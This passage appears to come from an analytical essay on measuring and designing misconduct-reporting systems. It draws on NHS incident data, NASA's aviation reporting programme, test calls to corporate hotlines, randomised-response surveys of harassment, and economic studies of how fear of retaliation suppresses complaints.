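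England's National Health Service (NHS) provides a much larger sample. In 2003 it began collecting reports of patient safety incidents (events that harmed a patient or could have) in a national database, the National Reporting and Learning System. Hospital researchers call the number of reports per 100 admissions a "reporting rate", but it is what we call report volume for companies, because nobody knows how many incidents staff noticed.

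*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared all of England's acute hospitals over 18 months. Hospitals that reported more incidents had a better safety culture, according to their staff, and better risk-management ratings from the body that handles negligence claims, but they did not have lower death rates. According to a later study, Hutchinson and colleagues attributed the lack of a link with death rates to how few incidents hospitals were reporting at the time.

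*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison after reporting had grown to more than a million reports a year. The study collected 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, and compared the trusts using about 400,000 reports from 2011.

| Measure | Correlation with report volume | Statistically significant? |
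|---|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for patients' condition | −0.01 | No |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 | No |
| Negligence claims per bed | −0.15 | No |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 | No |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | Yes |

Report volume was more closely related to how trusts treated reporting than to how many staff had seen something go wrong, as one would expect if the count mostly measures willingness to report. But the relationship is weak. With a correlation of −0.18, differences in perceived punishment account for only about 3% of the variation in report volume between trusts. The staff survey also gives only a rough idea of how many incidents there were.

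The result for deaths rules out a strong relationship, but not a modest one. Death rates may be a poor test, because only 0.9% of the reported incidents involved severe harm or death, and Howell and colleagues cite research in which the mortality index was only weakly related to avoidable deaths. A hospital could use its reports to prevent hundreds of minor drug errors without changing the index much. The correlation would also be close to zero if poor care raised the number of reports at some trusts and openness raised it at others.

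In the data from Howell and colleagues, hospitals with more reports did not have significantly fewer negligence claims. The correlation of −0.15 could be chance, and the link remained insignificant after adjustment for other hospital characteristics. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that these hospitals had fewer claims, which would match what Stubben and Welch found for lawsuits against companies. Reports of incidents that harmed a patient rose with claims. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may file such reports when they expect a claim, but a simpler explanation is that harm leads to both reports and claims. The English data are compatible with a small benefit like the one in the hotline study, but they don't confirm it.

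### The incidents that nobody records

Howell and colleagues also cite a 2007 study that checked the English database against patients' case notes and found that the database contained only 5% of the errors that had harmed patients. Starting from that rate, a hospital could cut its harmful errors by a fifth and still see the number reported rise by 60%, if staff began reporting 10% of them instead of 5%.

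The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has made similar checks. It reported in 2012 that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, and in 2025 that they had missed 49%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the 2025 figure is based on 266 harm events about which 154 hospitals answered questions, and inspectors couldn't tell whether the hospitals had captured another 16% of events.

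HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases, and that the hospital did not normally record events of that kind in 18%. Narrow definitions thus seem to account for more of the gap than fear does, although hospitals had little reason to mention fear to a federal inspector. The report also found that few of the captured events led to an investigation and even fewer to improvements, which gives staff a reasonable excuse not to report.

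A change of software can also change the figures sharply. The NHS closed its old database in June 2024 and moved hospitals to a new one. The monthly average of recorded fatal incidents rose from 558 before the transition to 1,273 after it, while incidents without harm rose by 3%, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026). NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. Its possible explanations include staff's unfamiliarity with the new system and the loss of a step that let trusts check an incident's severity before uploading it.

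Reporting rates still differ widely between hospitals. In the first three months of 2026, acute trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). NHS England warns against assuming that a low rate means safe care or that a high one means unsafe care.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

Aviation's best-known reporting system grew out of a crash in which an airliner hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Investigators discovered that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain, as *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts. That airline had quickly warned its own crews, but nobody had told other airlines.

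The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. According to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, it then decided that it would receive more information if another organisation collected the reports. It chose NASA, which does aviation research but cannot discipline pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. To keep the system independent, NASA pays for its director, and the FAA funds the rest (NASA, 2016). Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can all submit reports.

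Suppose a pilot misreads an instrument and climbs above her assigned altitude. To qualify for immunity, she must file a report within ten days, according to AVweb's *ASRS*. NASA's analysts study the report and remove her name, airline and anything else that could identify her. According to the flying website Boldmethod, they send back the top strip of the form, which carries her details, as proof that she filed, and then destroy the original. The anonymised account goes into a database that NASA uses to look for hazards and issue warnings.

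The FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, to discipline her, according to NASA (2021). If the FAA learns about the climb another way, it can still open a case, but she can show the strip and avoid the penalty. The immunity has exceptions, including accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. A mechanic who knowingly signed off a repair he hadn't done could not escape punishment by reporting it.

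NASA's procedure avoids the usual trade-off between confidential and anonymous reports. NASA knows who the reporter is during the analysis, so it can ask her questions, and afterwards it has no original that could leak. A company could copy this by having an outside body receive reports and pass on only anonymised versions, although in a small team the content might still reveal who the reporter is.

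The immunity is harder to copy. Pilots often report their own mistakes, and immunity from FAA penalties gives them a selfish reason to do so. An employee who reports a manager's fraud usually faces no penalty herself, so immunity helps her little, and she needs protection from the manager instead. Pilots also gain most from reporting mistakes that the FAA might discover anyway, so the database probably overrepresents those compared with mistakes that nobody else could have seen.

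### What the aviation reports have prevented

The system has persuaded people to report. NASA received its millionth report in March 2012 and had received more than 1.3 million by May 2017, according to NASA (2017). Linda Connell, the system's director in 2012, said that it had never breached a reporter's confidentiality, according to the business aviation trade association NBAA (2012).

The evidence that these reports prevent accidents is less direct. Connell credited them with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. She also said NASA had issued 116 alerts relevant to private and business flying in about a year and a half. So the reports reach people who can act on them, but this doesn't show how many accidents the rule or the alerts prevented. A falling accident rate wouldn't show this either, because aircraft,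 training and air traffic control have all improved since 1976.

*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a 2025 study of hospital reporting, identifies the assumption behind much of the case for such systems, which is that many near misses usually precede a harmful event and have the same causes. The mountain crash fits this assumption very well, but it is a single case, and it became the founding story because it fits.

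Even if the premise is true, a report prevents harm only if someone fixes the cause. English acute hospitals filed over four times as many reports in about a decade as NASA received in four decades. Yet *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, a 2018 commentary, cites long-term studies that suggest a lack of evidence that care has become safer.

### When a high count is good news

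A high number of incident reports is most clearly a good sign when someone has measured the harm separately. Suppose reviewers find 100 harm events in the charts of each of two hospitals, and staff had reported 51 of them at one and 14 at the other. The first hospital has the better reporting channel, even though it is no safer. A company could run a similar check on a small scale by auditing a random sample of expense claims and counting how many of the false ones a colleague had already reported.

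Without an independent check, report counts are more informative when they come from similar teams using the same system, as in Edmondson's study, but even there she couldn't tell how many errors people really made. Hospitals differ in their patients, staff and recording habits, so their total report counts are close to useless for comparing safety. Companies in the same hotline benchmark differ from one another at least as much as hospitals do.

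The kinds of incident reported may be more useful than the total number of reports. In Hutchinson and colleagues' data, slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of reports at hospitals that reported more. A fall is harder to hide than a wrong dose, which only one nurse may know about, so the extra reports probably included more incidents that staff could have kept quiet about.

A compliance officer could likewise count the hotline reports that would have been easy to suppress, such as those about falsified accounts or senior managers, and compare that number with what audits later find.

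## Experiments and test reports to company hotlines

Companies rarely have a separate record, like patients' charts, to check hotline reports against. Some researchers therefore send a hotline a report whose content they already know. Others change the channel or the rules for a randomly chosen part of a group and compare what the two parts report.

### Test reports to large American companies

In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies to test whether they worked. He drew the companies at random from the S&P 500 and an index of mid-sized firms, so they were larger than most listed companies and probably had better-staffed compliance departments.

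He called the phone lines and followed the web links, then sent anonymous inquiries by web form or email. He had planned to report by phone too, but dropped the idea because operators wrote down the same story very differently. One firm's line also cut him off twice, the second time while the operator was looking up a PIN for follow-up calls.

Each inquiry described a worrying situation and asked what to do about it. Companies seldom tell a reporter how an investigation ended, so a question was more likely than an accusation to get a visible answer. Asking a question also reduced a risk that had worried the university's lawyers, that a company would spend money investigating something that had never happened. The figures below come from Soltes's 2018 draft of the paper.

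| Inquiry | Firms | Closed or unanswered after two weeks | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city council member with influence over zoning wants to use the company car park for his child's school | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 days |
| A supervisor wants to hold back invoices | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 days |
| A colleague appears in a photo from a neo-Nazi rally | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 days |
| A manager gives an account to staff who drink with the client, passing over someone whose religion forbids alcohol | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 days |

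About nine in ten inquiries got an answer, usually within a week. This is evidence against the suspicion that companies set up hotlines for show and ignore the messages they receive.

The answers were less consistent. On the car park question, 46 firms gave a definite answer without asking for more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. One called the request a way to be a good steward to the community, while another said its anti-bribery policy specifically prohibited it. On the invoices, some firms saw possible fraud and others saw ordinary cash management. Two firms sent the employee to human resources, although the question was about accounting.

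### Dead links and discouraged callers

Of the 231 firms whose hotlines Soltes could test, 49 had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, bounced emails or a website that didn't work. One supposedly anonymous email hotline accepted messages only from company accounts. At another firm, the employee who answered the phone told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take his anonymous report.

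The one-fifth figure slightly overstates the problem. The most common obstacle, 20 of the 53 that Soltes found, was a link to a hotline vendor's general page, where a persistent employee could learn that they needed to ask their own firm for the right address. Asking would reveal to someone at the firm that they wanted to report something. Websites accounted for 43 of the obstacles and phone lines for only five, although 214 firms had a phone line. Only four firms had more than one obstacle, so many of the others probably had a second channel that worked. Soltes suspects that most of the faulty hotlines once worked but stopped working because nobody checked them.

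Another 33 firms, or 13% of the sample, discouraged anonymity in their codes of conduct. Some warned that they might be unable to investigate anonymous reports thoroughly. Others encouraged callers to give their names, a mild form of discouragement that is reasonable because investigators often need to ask more questions.

Firms that seemed likely to have weak financial controls were more likely to discourage anonymity, as were firms with more regulatory violations. The estimated chance of discouraging it was 10% for a firm with one recent violation and 17% for a firm with three. These results don't establish that troubled companies sabotage their hotlines, because the firms with weaker predicted controls also had fewer obstacles on their reporting channels. Soltes left the anonymity result out of the published paper's abstract, so I put less weight on it than on the finding about obstacles.

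A reply to a test inquiry shows that somebody read it, but not that anyone would investigate a real allegation. Soltes never answered the firms' follow-up questions, and his employees were fictitious, so the test could not measure retaliation. He quotes a manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately, though the hotline could still have passed Soltes's test. Seven calls over two years about one theft scheme produced no result, and the scheme cost the company more than $100,000. A proper investigation of the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

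Sending test reports to a company hotline is cheap and easy to repeat. Soltes suggests that the FBI call a company's hotline before prosecutors give the company credit for having one.

### Why acting on every report can silence people

A company that promptly investigates every report can make reporters easy to identify, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) showed in a mathematical model in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*. The model has three players: someone who may misbehave, a witness, and a superior who can intervene but has to rely on the witness's word.

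Suppose a purchasing manager is taking money from fake suppliers and his clerk has noticed. Head office audits managers only when it receives a report. The manager tells the clerk that if anyone ever audits him, he'll make sure she loses her job. She is safe if she stays silent but certain to be punished if she reports him, because the audit would prove that she talked. An anonymous hotline doesn't help her if she is the only person who could have called it. The manager doesn't have to carry out the threat as long as it keeps her silent.

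The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, describes how a superior shuts down communication by responding too readily to reports. The remedy is to make the response less revealing. Head office could audit some managers at random, so that an audit no longer proves that anyone complained. It could also leave some reports without a visible response.

The table compares three policies, assuming that the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the clerk will report him.

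| Policy | Audit if she reports | Audit if she is silent | Extra risk of an audit from reporting | Chance that she reported, given an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit on reports only | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100% |
| Add random audits | 100% | 20% | 80 points | 68% |
| Random audits, and act on half of reports | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 46% |

Random audits protect the clerk because the manager can't be sure that she talked, so he may hesitate to punish her. If he punishes her after every audit, whether or not she talked, she has less reason to stay silent because silence no longer keeps her safe.

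The drawback is that head office audits innocent managers and, under the third policy, ignores half of the reports. Ignoring reports would be hard to defend to a victim and hard to reconcile with the European Union's directive, which requires companies to follow up on them. For most companies, the practical lesson is probably to add random checks without ignoring any reports.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also suggest getting people to complain first, then increasing enforcement while keeping each intervention equally uninformative about who complained. Head office might begin by auditing 10% of managers after a report and 5% without one, and later move to 80% and 40%. The ratio stays at two to one, so the manager learns no more from an audit about whether his clerk complained than he did before. The benefit and danger of reporting both grow eightfold, so a clerk who was willing to report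 at the start should still be willing.

If willingness to report stays the same while enforcement rises, a fall in complaints is more likely to mean less misconduct. Under an ordinary crackdown, complaints could instead fall because managers respond with worse threats. The model can put limits on how much misconduct there is even if some witnesses lie, but it assumes that head office sticks to its announced policy. That may be difficult after a scandal, when a board will be under pressure to pursue every complaint as visibly as possible.

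### A survey in which no "yes" proves anything

The same idea works for surveys. In a garbled survey, the computer randomly turns some "no" answers into "yes" and never changes a "yes". Anyone whose "yes" leaks can say that they answered "no" and the computer changed it.

Suppose the computer flips 20% of the "no" answers, and 36% of the final records are "yes". The true share is easy to recover:

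true share = (recorded share − flip rate) ÷ (1 − flip rate) = (0.36 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 20%

Of 1,000 workers, 200 answered "yes" and 800 answered "no". The computer changed 160 of the 800 "no" answers to "yes", so 360 were recorded as "yes". A recorded "yes" therefore matches the worker's actual answer only 56% of the time (200 of 360). The company can estimate how common the problem is without knowing which workers are affected.

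The method better protects workers who answer "yes" when the problem is rarer. If only 5% of workers really answer "yes", 24% of the records will be "yes", and only about one in five of those will come from a worker who gave that answer. But the added "yes" records also make the estimate less precise. In a survey of 1,000 people, the typical sampling error for a true share of 5% rises from 0.7 percentage points to 1.7 if the computer decides independently for each person whether to record a "yes" regardless of the answer. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by deciding beforehand that exactly two in every ten records will be "yes" whatever those people say, which lowers the error to about 0.8 points.

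An older method, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, leaves the randomising to the respondent. In one version, people privately roll a die, answer "yes" if it shows a one or a two, and otherwise tell the truth. But a frightened worker who rolls a one can still answer "no". As more people do this, each remaining "yes" becomes more incriminating, until nobody wants to give one. When a computer does the randomising, it records some answers as "yes" even if every worker answers "no", so a recorded "yes" doesn't reveal what the worker answered.

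### Harassment in two Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried a garbled survey on workers at two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, with the company's permission. They interviewed 2,245 people by phone outside working hours and analysed 2,143 of the interviews. They dropped the other 102, nearly all because one interviewer hadn't followed the procedure. About four in five respondents were women.

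Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About half, chosen at random, answered directly. The others first heard that the system would record at least one in five responses as "yes". The researchers tested two other ways of reassuring workers: chatting about family and hobbies first, and not asking which team they belonged to.

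Compared with the ordinary survey, garbling raised reports of threats by 45%, of sexual harassment by 271% and of physical harassment by 290%. Hardly anyone had reported sexual or physical harassment in the ordinary survey. Neither friendly conversation nor leaving out the team had a clear effect. The table pools all the versions of each survey.

| Harassment by supervisor | Share reporting it when asked directly | Share reporting it in the garbled survey |
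|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The study also gives a rough estimate of the reporting rate, which company hotline records can't provide. The researchers asked workers who said in the direct survey that they had been harassed whether they had also used one of the factory's internal channels. Based on their answers, 3.7% of all workers had reported threats to the company, 1.0% had reported physical harassment and 1.9% had reported sexual harassment. If the workers who disclosed harassment only in the garbled survey had told nobody else, the internal channels received reports of between a sixth and just over a quarter of the harassment that survey found. The true rate could be lower, because some victims probably answered "no" even in the garbled survey.

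Two results suggest that garbling itself increased reporting, beyond any effect of telling workers it was safe to talk. First, about 9% of workers got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers treated all of those workers' answers as "no", the increases shrank but remained clear, at 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Second, everyone also answered a sensitive question about leave requests directly, without garbling, and workers in the garbled group were no more likely to complain in response to it. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out the reassuring wording as an explanation, and they propose a trial in which the computer flips only one answer in a hundred.

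When the question was about threats, garbling increased reporting by 12 percentage points among men and 3 among women. The friendly conversation, if anything, seemed to make men less willing to report threats or sexual harassment. All the interviewers were women, and the researchers think small talk with an unknown woman may have made men suspicious. Those estimates are too imprecise to rely on, but they suggest that a method that works in one workforce may fail in another.

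### What a company could do with garbled answers

Boudreau and colleagues also estimate from the garbled data that 40% of teams had at least one victim of sexual harassment, and that only 8% of those teams had more than one. They conclude that victims are isolated, and that a rule requiring several accusers before anyone acts would miss most cases.

I think this overstates how alone the victims were. The estimates use about seven surveyed workers per team, while the average team had 53 members. If 7.7% of workers were victims, a team of that size would have about four. The supervisor's other victims may not have been surveyed.

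The warning about rules that require several accusers may still be right for another reason. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) analyses a model in which a court adds up accusations to decide whether someone has committed at least one offence. If the punishment is severe and witnesses fear retaliation, the accusations can become almost worthless as evidence, and offences remain common. This result is only theoretical so far, but it is a reason not to treat the number of accusers as a simple measure of guilt.

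A garbled answer is weak evidence against any particular supervisor. When the true rate of sexual harassment is 7.7%, only 29% of recorded "yes" answers are true. Such an answer might justify training or a closer annual review, but dismissal requires a witness who is willing to report without garbling.

The survey also had almost no consequences for supervisors, since senior managers saw only overall results. If promotions depended on the answers, supervisors would have more reason to threaten people and workers would have more reason to lie. Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody lied. As a partial check, they looked for larger effects among workers with enough schooling to take a supervisor's job, but found no consistent pattern.

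The experiment covered one manufacturer that had volunteered, so it can't show how the method would work in a company that doesn't want to uncover harassment. It also didn't test whether harassment fell afterwards. Three of the researchers have since run a larger trial with a Bangladeshi workers' helpline. That trial, Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being*, assigned whole factories at random and surveyed workers repeatedly over a year, which makes it better suited to testing whether a channel improves workers' lives.

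### Legal protection in the laboratory

Legal protection tries to make it safe for reporters to be known, rather than hiding them as garbling does. Report counts can't show whether legal protection works, so Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, used a laboratory game in which they could see all misconduct, reported or not.

One participant played an employer, who could break the rules. Another played an employee, who could report the employer truthfully or falsely. A third played a prosecutor, who could investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee. Some employees had low productivity, so the employer would profit from dismissing them anyway.

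The researchers compared four rules:

- No employee had protection.
- Any employee who filed a report kept their job.
- An employee kept their job if the report led to an investigation.
- An employee kept their job only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct.

All three kinds of protection made employees more willing to report real misconduct. But when a report was enough to save a job, low-productivity employees also filed false ones. Prosecutors noticed that reports had become less reliable and responded to them less often. Misconduct did not fall as the researchers' model had predicted.

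An invented example shows how protecting whistleblowers can increase true reports but reduce enforcement. Suppose 40 of 100 employers break the rules. Without protection, half of the 40 witnesses report it and nobody makes a false claim, so the prosecutor gets 20 reports, all true. With protection, 36 of the 40 witnesses report, but so do 24 employees of honest employers who want to keep their jobs. The prosecutor now gets 60 reports, of which 60% are true. If an investigation is worthwhile only when at least two-thirds of reports are true, the prosecutor would investigate all 20 reports in the first case and none of the 60 in the second. The participants reacted in the same direction, but less strongly.

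When protection depended on a confirmed report, false claims were much rarer and misconduct was less common than when everyone who filed was protected. Copying the confirmation requirement into law would still be a mistake, because investigators outside the laboratory often fail to prove misconduct that really happened, particularly when the culprit controls the records. An honest clerk's job would then depend on how well somebody else investigated. American and European laws instead base protection on whether she had reasonable grounds for what she reported.

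The game also made lying unusually attractive. Weak employees knew they faced dismissal, a false report guaranteed their jobs, and every report met the legal standard for protection. Real agencies, by contrast, reject many claims. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that OSHA dismissed 56% of the nearly 28,000 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, although even a true claim can fail because of a missed deadline or weak evidence.

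Whistleblowers Blog's *Major Study Busts the Myth of the Vengeful Whistleblower* quotes Theo Nyreröd, a researcher who sees no evidence that reporting channels attract many malicious reports. The site campaigns for whistleblowers, but his view is compatible with the experiment, because hotlines don't usually guarantee every caller's job and so give people much less reason to lie. The laboratory result is best read as a warning about automatic job protection, not as an estimate of how often whistleblowers lie.

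*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) points out that penalties for misconduct may influence potential whistleblowers as well as wrongdoers. This is plausible, since few people would risk their job to report a theft if the thief would only get a mild warning.

### Whether an anonymous hotline displaces named reports

When a company adds an anonymous hotline, some people who would have gone to a manager may use the hotline instead. That could be a loss, because investigators find named reports easier to follow up. Kaplan and Schultz (2007), in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, tested for this shift with 90 evening MBA students, who averaged almost nine years of work experience. The analysis covered the 73 who correctly remembered a detail about the company's internal auditors.

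The students read three stories and rated how likely they would be to report what happened in each, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). Everyone could report by name to management or to internal audit. A randomly chosen group could also use an anonymous hotline run by an outside firm.

| Story | Report to management, no hotline available | Report to management, hotline available | Report to the hotline |
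|---|---|---|---|
| A division manager counts an extra week's sales to meet a target | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| A purchasing manager seems to be paying fake suppliers | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| A consultant lies about failed computer tests | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

In the two fraud stories, where the culprit was the employee's own boss, people said they were less likely to report to management or internal audit when a hotline was available. The hotline made little difference when the culprit was an outside consultant, whom most people were willing to report by name. The quality of the internal audit department had no clear effect.

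Kaplan and Schultz also suggest that the hotline reduced reporting through every channel, because students said they were less likely to use the hotline than other students were to go to management when there was no hotline. I don't think this follows. Suppose half of employees would certainly use the hotline and never go to management, and the other half would do the opposite. Each channel would get a middling average rating even though every employee would report. To find out how a hotline affects reporting, researchers need to ask how likely people are to report by any route or, better, observe whether they do.

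The students also rated only how likely they would be to report imaginary colleagues, so they risked nothing by their answers. A real employee might fear losing income or angering a boss. That fear should make anonymity matter more in a real office, so the experiment may understate its effect there.

The practical drawbacks of anonymity may also be shrinking. Young (2015), in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, tested simulated exchanges between an investigator and an employee reporting financial wrongdoing. Two-way messages narrowed the credibility gap between anonymous and named reporters. Many web hotlines already allow such messages by giving the reporter a PIN and password to check for questions. However, Soltes found four firms that used only an answering machine or answering service for their phone hotline, so they could not ask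 anonymous callers questions.

### A team of ten in which two people know

Kaplan and Schultz also asked students to rate, from 1 to 9, how much trouble or risk a report would bring. Anonymous reports averaged 3.7 and named ones 6.6, so students thought anonymity would reduce the danger but not remove it. They rated an anonymous report riskiest in the story about the extra week's sales, at 4.8, compared with 3.4 in the one about fake suppliers, but rated named reports in those two stories about equally risky. One likely reason for the difference in the anonymous ratings is that the accountant in the sales story had already challenged the division manager, who would know at once whom to suspect.

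In a team of ten, for example, only a clerk and an accountant might know that a supplier's deliveries never arrive. If someone reports this anonymously, the manager has two suspects instead of ten. With no other clues, he would give each a 50% chance of being the reporter. If the accountant is an old friend of his, he may be nearly certain that it was the clerk. He could also punish both.

A garbled survey protects these two much less than it protected the garment workers. The computer may record a "yes" for some of the other eight, but the manager knows that they couldn't have seen anything, so their records don't protect the clerk. If he already thought there was a 50% chance that she would complain, and the computer changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes", seeing a "yes" next to her name raises his estimate to 83%. For a worker he had suspected at 10%, it would rise to only 36%. Garbling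 works best for broad questions that anyone on the team might answer "yes" to, such as whether the supervisor has threatened them.

Fixing the number of flipped records makes small teams even less safe. If a manager knows that the computer assigns exactly two "yes" records to a team of ten, and he sees three, he knows somebody complained. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that this way of reducing noise gives workers less protection if the data leak.

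Random audits help more, but how much depends on how likely the manager already thought a report was. Suppose head office audits after every report and in a quarter of cases without one. If he thought it 50% likely that one of the two possible reporters would report him, an audit raises that to 80%, or 40% for each of them. That is only slightly better than the 50% each would face if the audit proved that one of them had reported him. If he thought a report only 5% likely, an audit raises that to 17%, or about 9% each.

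The clerk is therefore safest if she reports before the manager has any reason to suspect her. Many companies tell staff to raise concerns with their line manager first, which is reasonable advice for honest mistakes. But if the manager is the culprit, a clerk who follows this advice loses most of her anonymity before she calls the hotline.

An investigator can restore some of the reporter's anonymity by making it plausible that the information came from someone else. For example, internal audit could request delivery slips from every department and appear to discover the missing ones that way. This takes time, during which the thefts may continue, and it can't work if the matter is urgent or if nobody else could have found the evidence. When only two other people know about the thefts, the company has to assume that the manager will guess who reported him. Before it starts asking questions,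 it has to stop him from making decisions about their pay and jobs.

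## Natural experiments on the cost of retaliation

Laboratory games don't put real jobs at risk, and researchers can't fire people at random to see whether their colleagues stop complaining. Economists instead look for outside events that made losing a job more or less harmful for some workers but not others. If fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, workers should complain more when losing their job would harm them less.

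Suppose one state makes its unemployment benefits more generous, and safety complaints there rise from 20 to 26 per 100,000 workers. In a neighbouring state that left its benefits alone, they rise from 20 to 22. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (26 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 4 complaints per 100,000 workers

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both states equally, such as a national news story about factory fires. It fails if something else changed in only one state at the same time.

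A rise in benefits should at first change only the reporting rate, because it doesn't make worksites more dangerous. Employers may later notice that their staff have become more or less willing to report, and adjust their own behaviour in response, which could also change the amount of misconduct.

### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which reduce how much a worker loses if fired for complaining. After benefits rose, employees at each facility filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and violations and penalties also increased. These results suggest that fear of being fired suppresses complaints, but the abstract gives no effect sizes, so we can't estimate how many from it.

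The rise in violations helps to rule out the possibility that the extra complaints were simply false. Suppose inspectors had been confirming half of the complaints at a group of factories, and complaints rise from 100 to 120. If the extra 20 are all false, inspectors will still confirm 50. If they now confirm 60, the extra complaints were as accurate as the old ones. Higher unemployment benefits shouldn't make a factory break more rules, so employees most likely already knew about these violations and had kept quiet.

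This argument has a gap, because an inspector who visits on a false tip may find a different violation. Some of the increase could therefore come from extra visits rather than from what employees knew.

The effects were concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos expected retaliation to be more likely. Fear of retaliation would produce this pattern, because insurance against being fired matters little to employees who don't expect to be fired for complaining. But firms with weak controls probably also break more rules, which gives their employees more to report once they feel safer.

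The complaint data are also incomplete. Sussek (2023), in *Minority Whistleblowers*, notes that OSHA's public data include only complaints tied to enforcement, and lists this study among those that relied on a subset of cases. If OSHA began pursuing more complaints in the same places and at the same time that benefits rose, the count could increase even if people were no more willing to complain.

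### Sexual harassment charges when jobs are scarce

In anonymous surveys, at least 1 in 28 American workers report sexual harassment at work each year, but only 1 in 11,000 files a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law (Dahl and Knepper, 2022, *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*). This means that about one victim in 400 files a charge.

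Dahl and Knepper could not count the charges that victims never filed, so they looked at the strength of the ones they did. In their model, a worker files a charge if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss from retaliation:

chance of winning × benefit of winning ≥ chance of being fired × loss from being fired

A worker can expect to gain more from reporting harassment when it is more serious, because the case is easier to win and ending the harassment is worth more to her. Her loss if she is fired in retaliation depends on how easily she could find another job and what income she would have until then.

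Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and, if fired, would have a 50% chance of finding a new job at $900. Being fired would cost her an average of about $283 a week if unemployment benefits are $535 a week, and $375 if they are $350. A fall in her chance of finding a job from 50% to 30% would have a similar effect to the benefit cut. In either case, she needs a stronger complaint for filing to be worth the risk, so the share of charges with merit should rise. The EEOC counts a charge as having merit if the employer settles, the worker withdraws it after receiving benefits, or investigators find reasonable cause.

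From 2000 to 2016, each extra percentage point of unemployment raised the share of charges with merit by roughly 0.5% to 1% of its usual level of 27%. Even the rise in unemployment from 4.5% to 10% in the Great Recession would have increased the share by only about 1.5 percentage points.

A benefit cut in North Carolina had a larger effect. In July 2013 the state reduced its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20, which halved the most a person could receive to about $7,000. The state made the cut because its unemployment fund was close to insolvency, not because the job market had suddenly changed. The share of charges with merit rose by 7 percentage points relative to other Southern states, from a base of 21%, and stayed higher for three years.

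North Carolina's raw share rose from 21.1% to 24.7%, so about half of the estimated effect seems to come from a continued decline in the comparison states. The estimate also relies on only one state. When Dahl and Knepper repeated the calculation for states that had made no such cut, North Carolina's increase was among the largest, but the other states' results were noisy. Georgia, which made a milder cut, had a similar rise, while other states with mild cuts had no consistent pattern.

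The number of charges in North Carolina barely changed, which is harder to explain. If victims had only become more selective about filing, it should have fallen. Dahl and Knepper argue that employers tolerated more harassment once they expected fewer people to report it, and that charges from these new cases replaced the ones that frightened victims no longer filed. They also found that Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose 150% above their January 2004 level during the Great Recession, while charges hardly changed. But some of those searches may have come from managers worried about lawsuits, and a single national recession provides little evidence.

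Another possible explanation for the recession results is that employers short of money defended themselves less well, which would raise the share of charges with merit even if victims' behaviour did not change. The North Carolina result is evidence against this explanation, because cutting public benefits did not take money from employers.

Dahl and Knepper estimate that the cut kept workers from filing 307 charges, or 28% of those they would otherwise have filed. They assume that the EEOC would have found no merit in any of the unfiled charges. They call this conservative because, if some had merit, more charges must have gone unfiled to explain the change. These figures come from a draft of a study they published in the American Economic Review in 2026.

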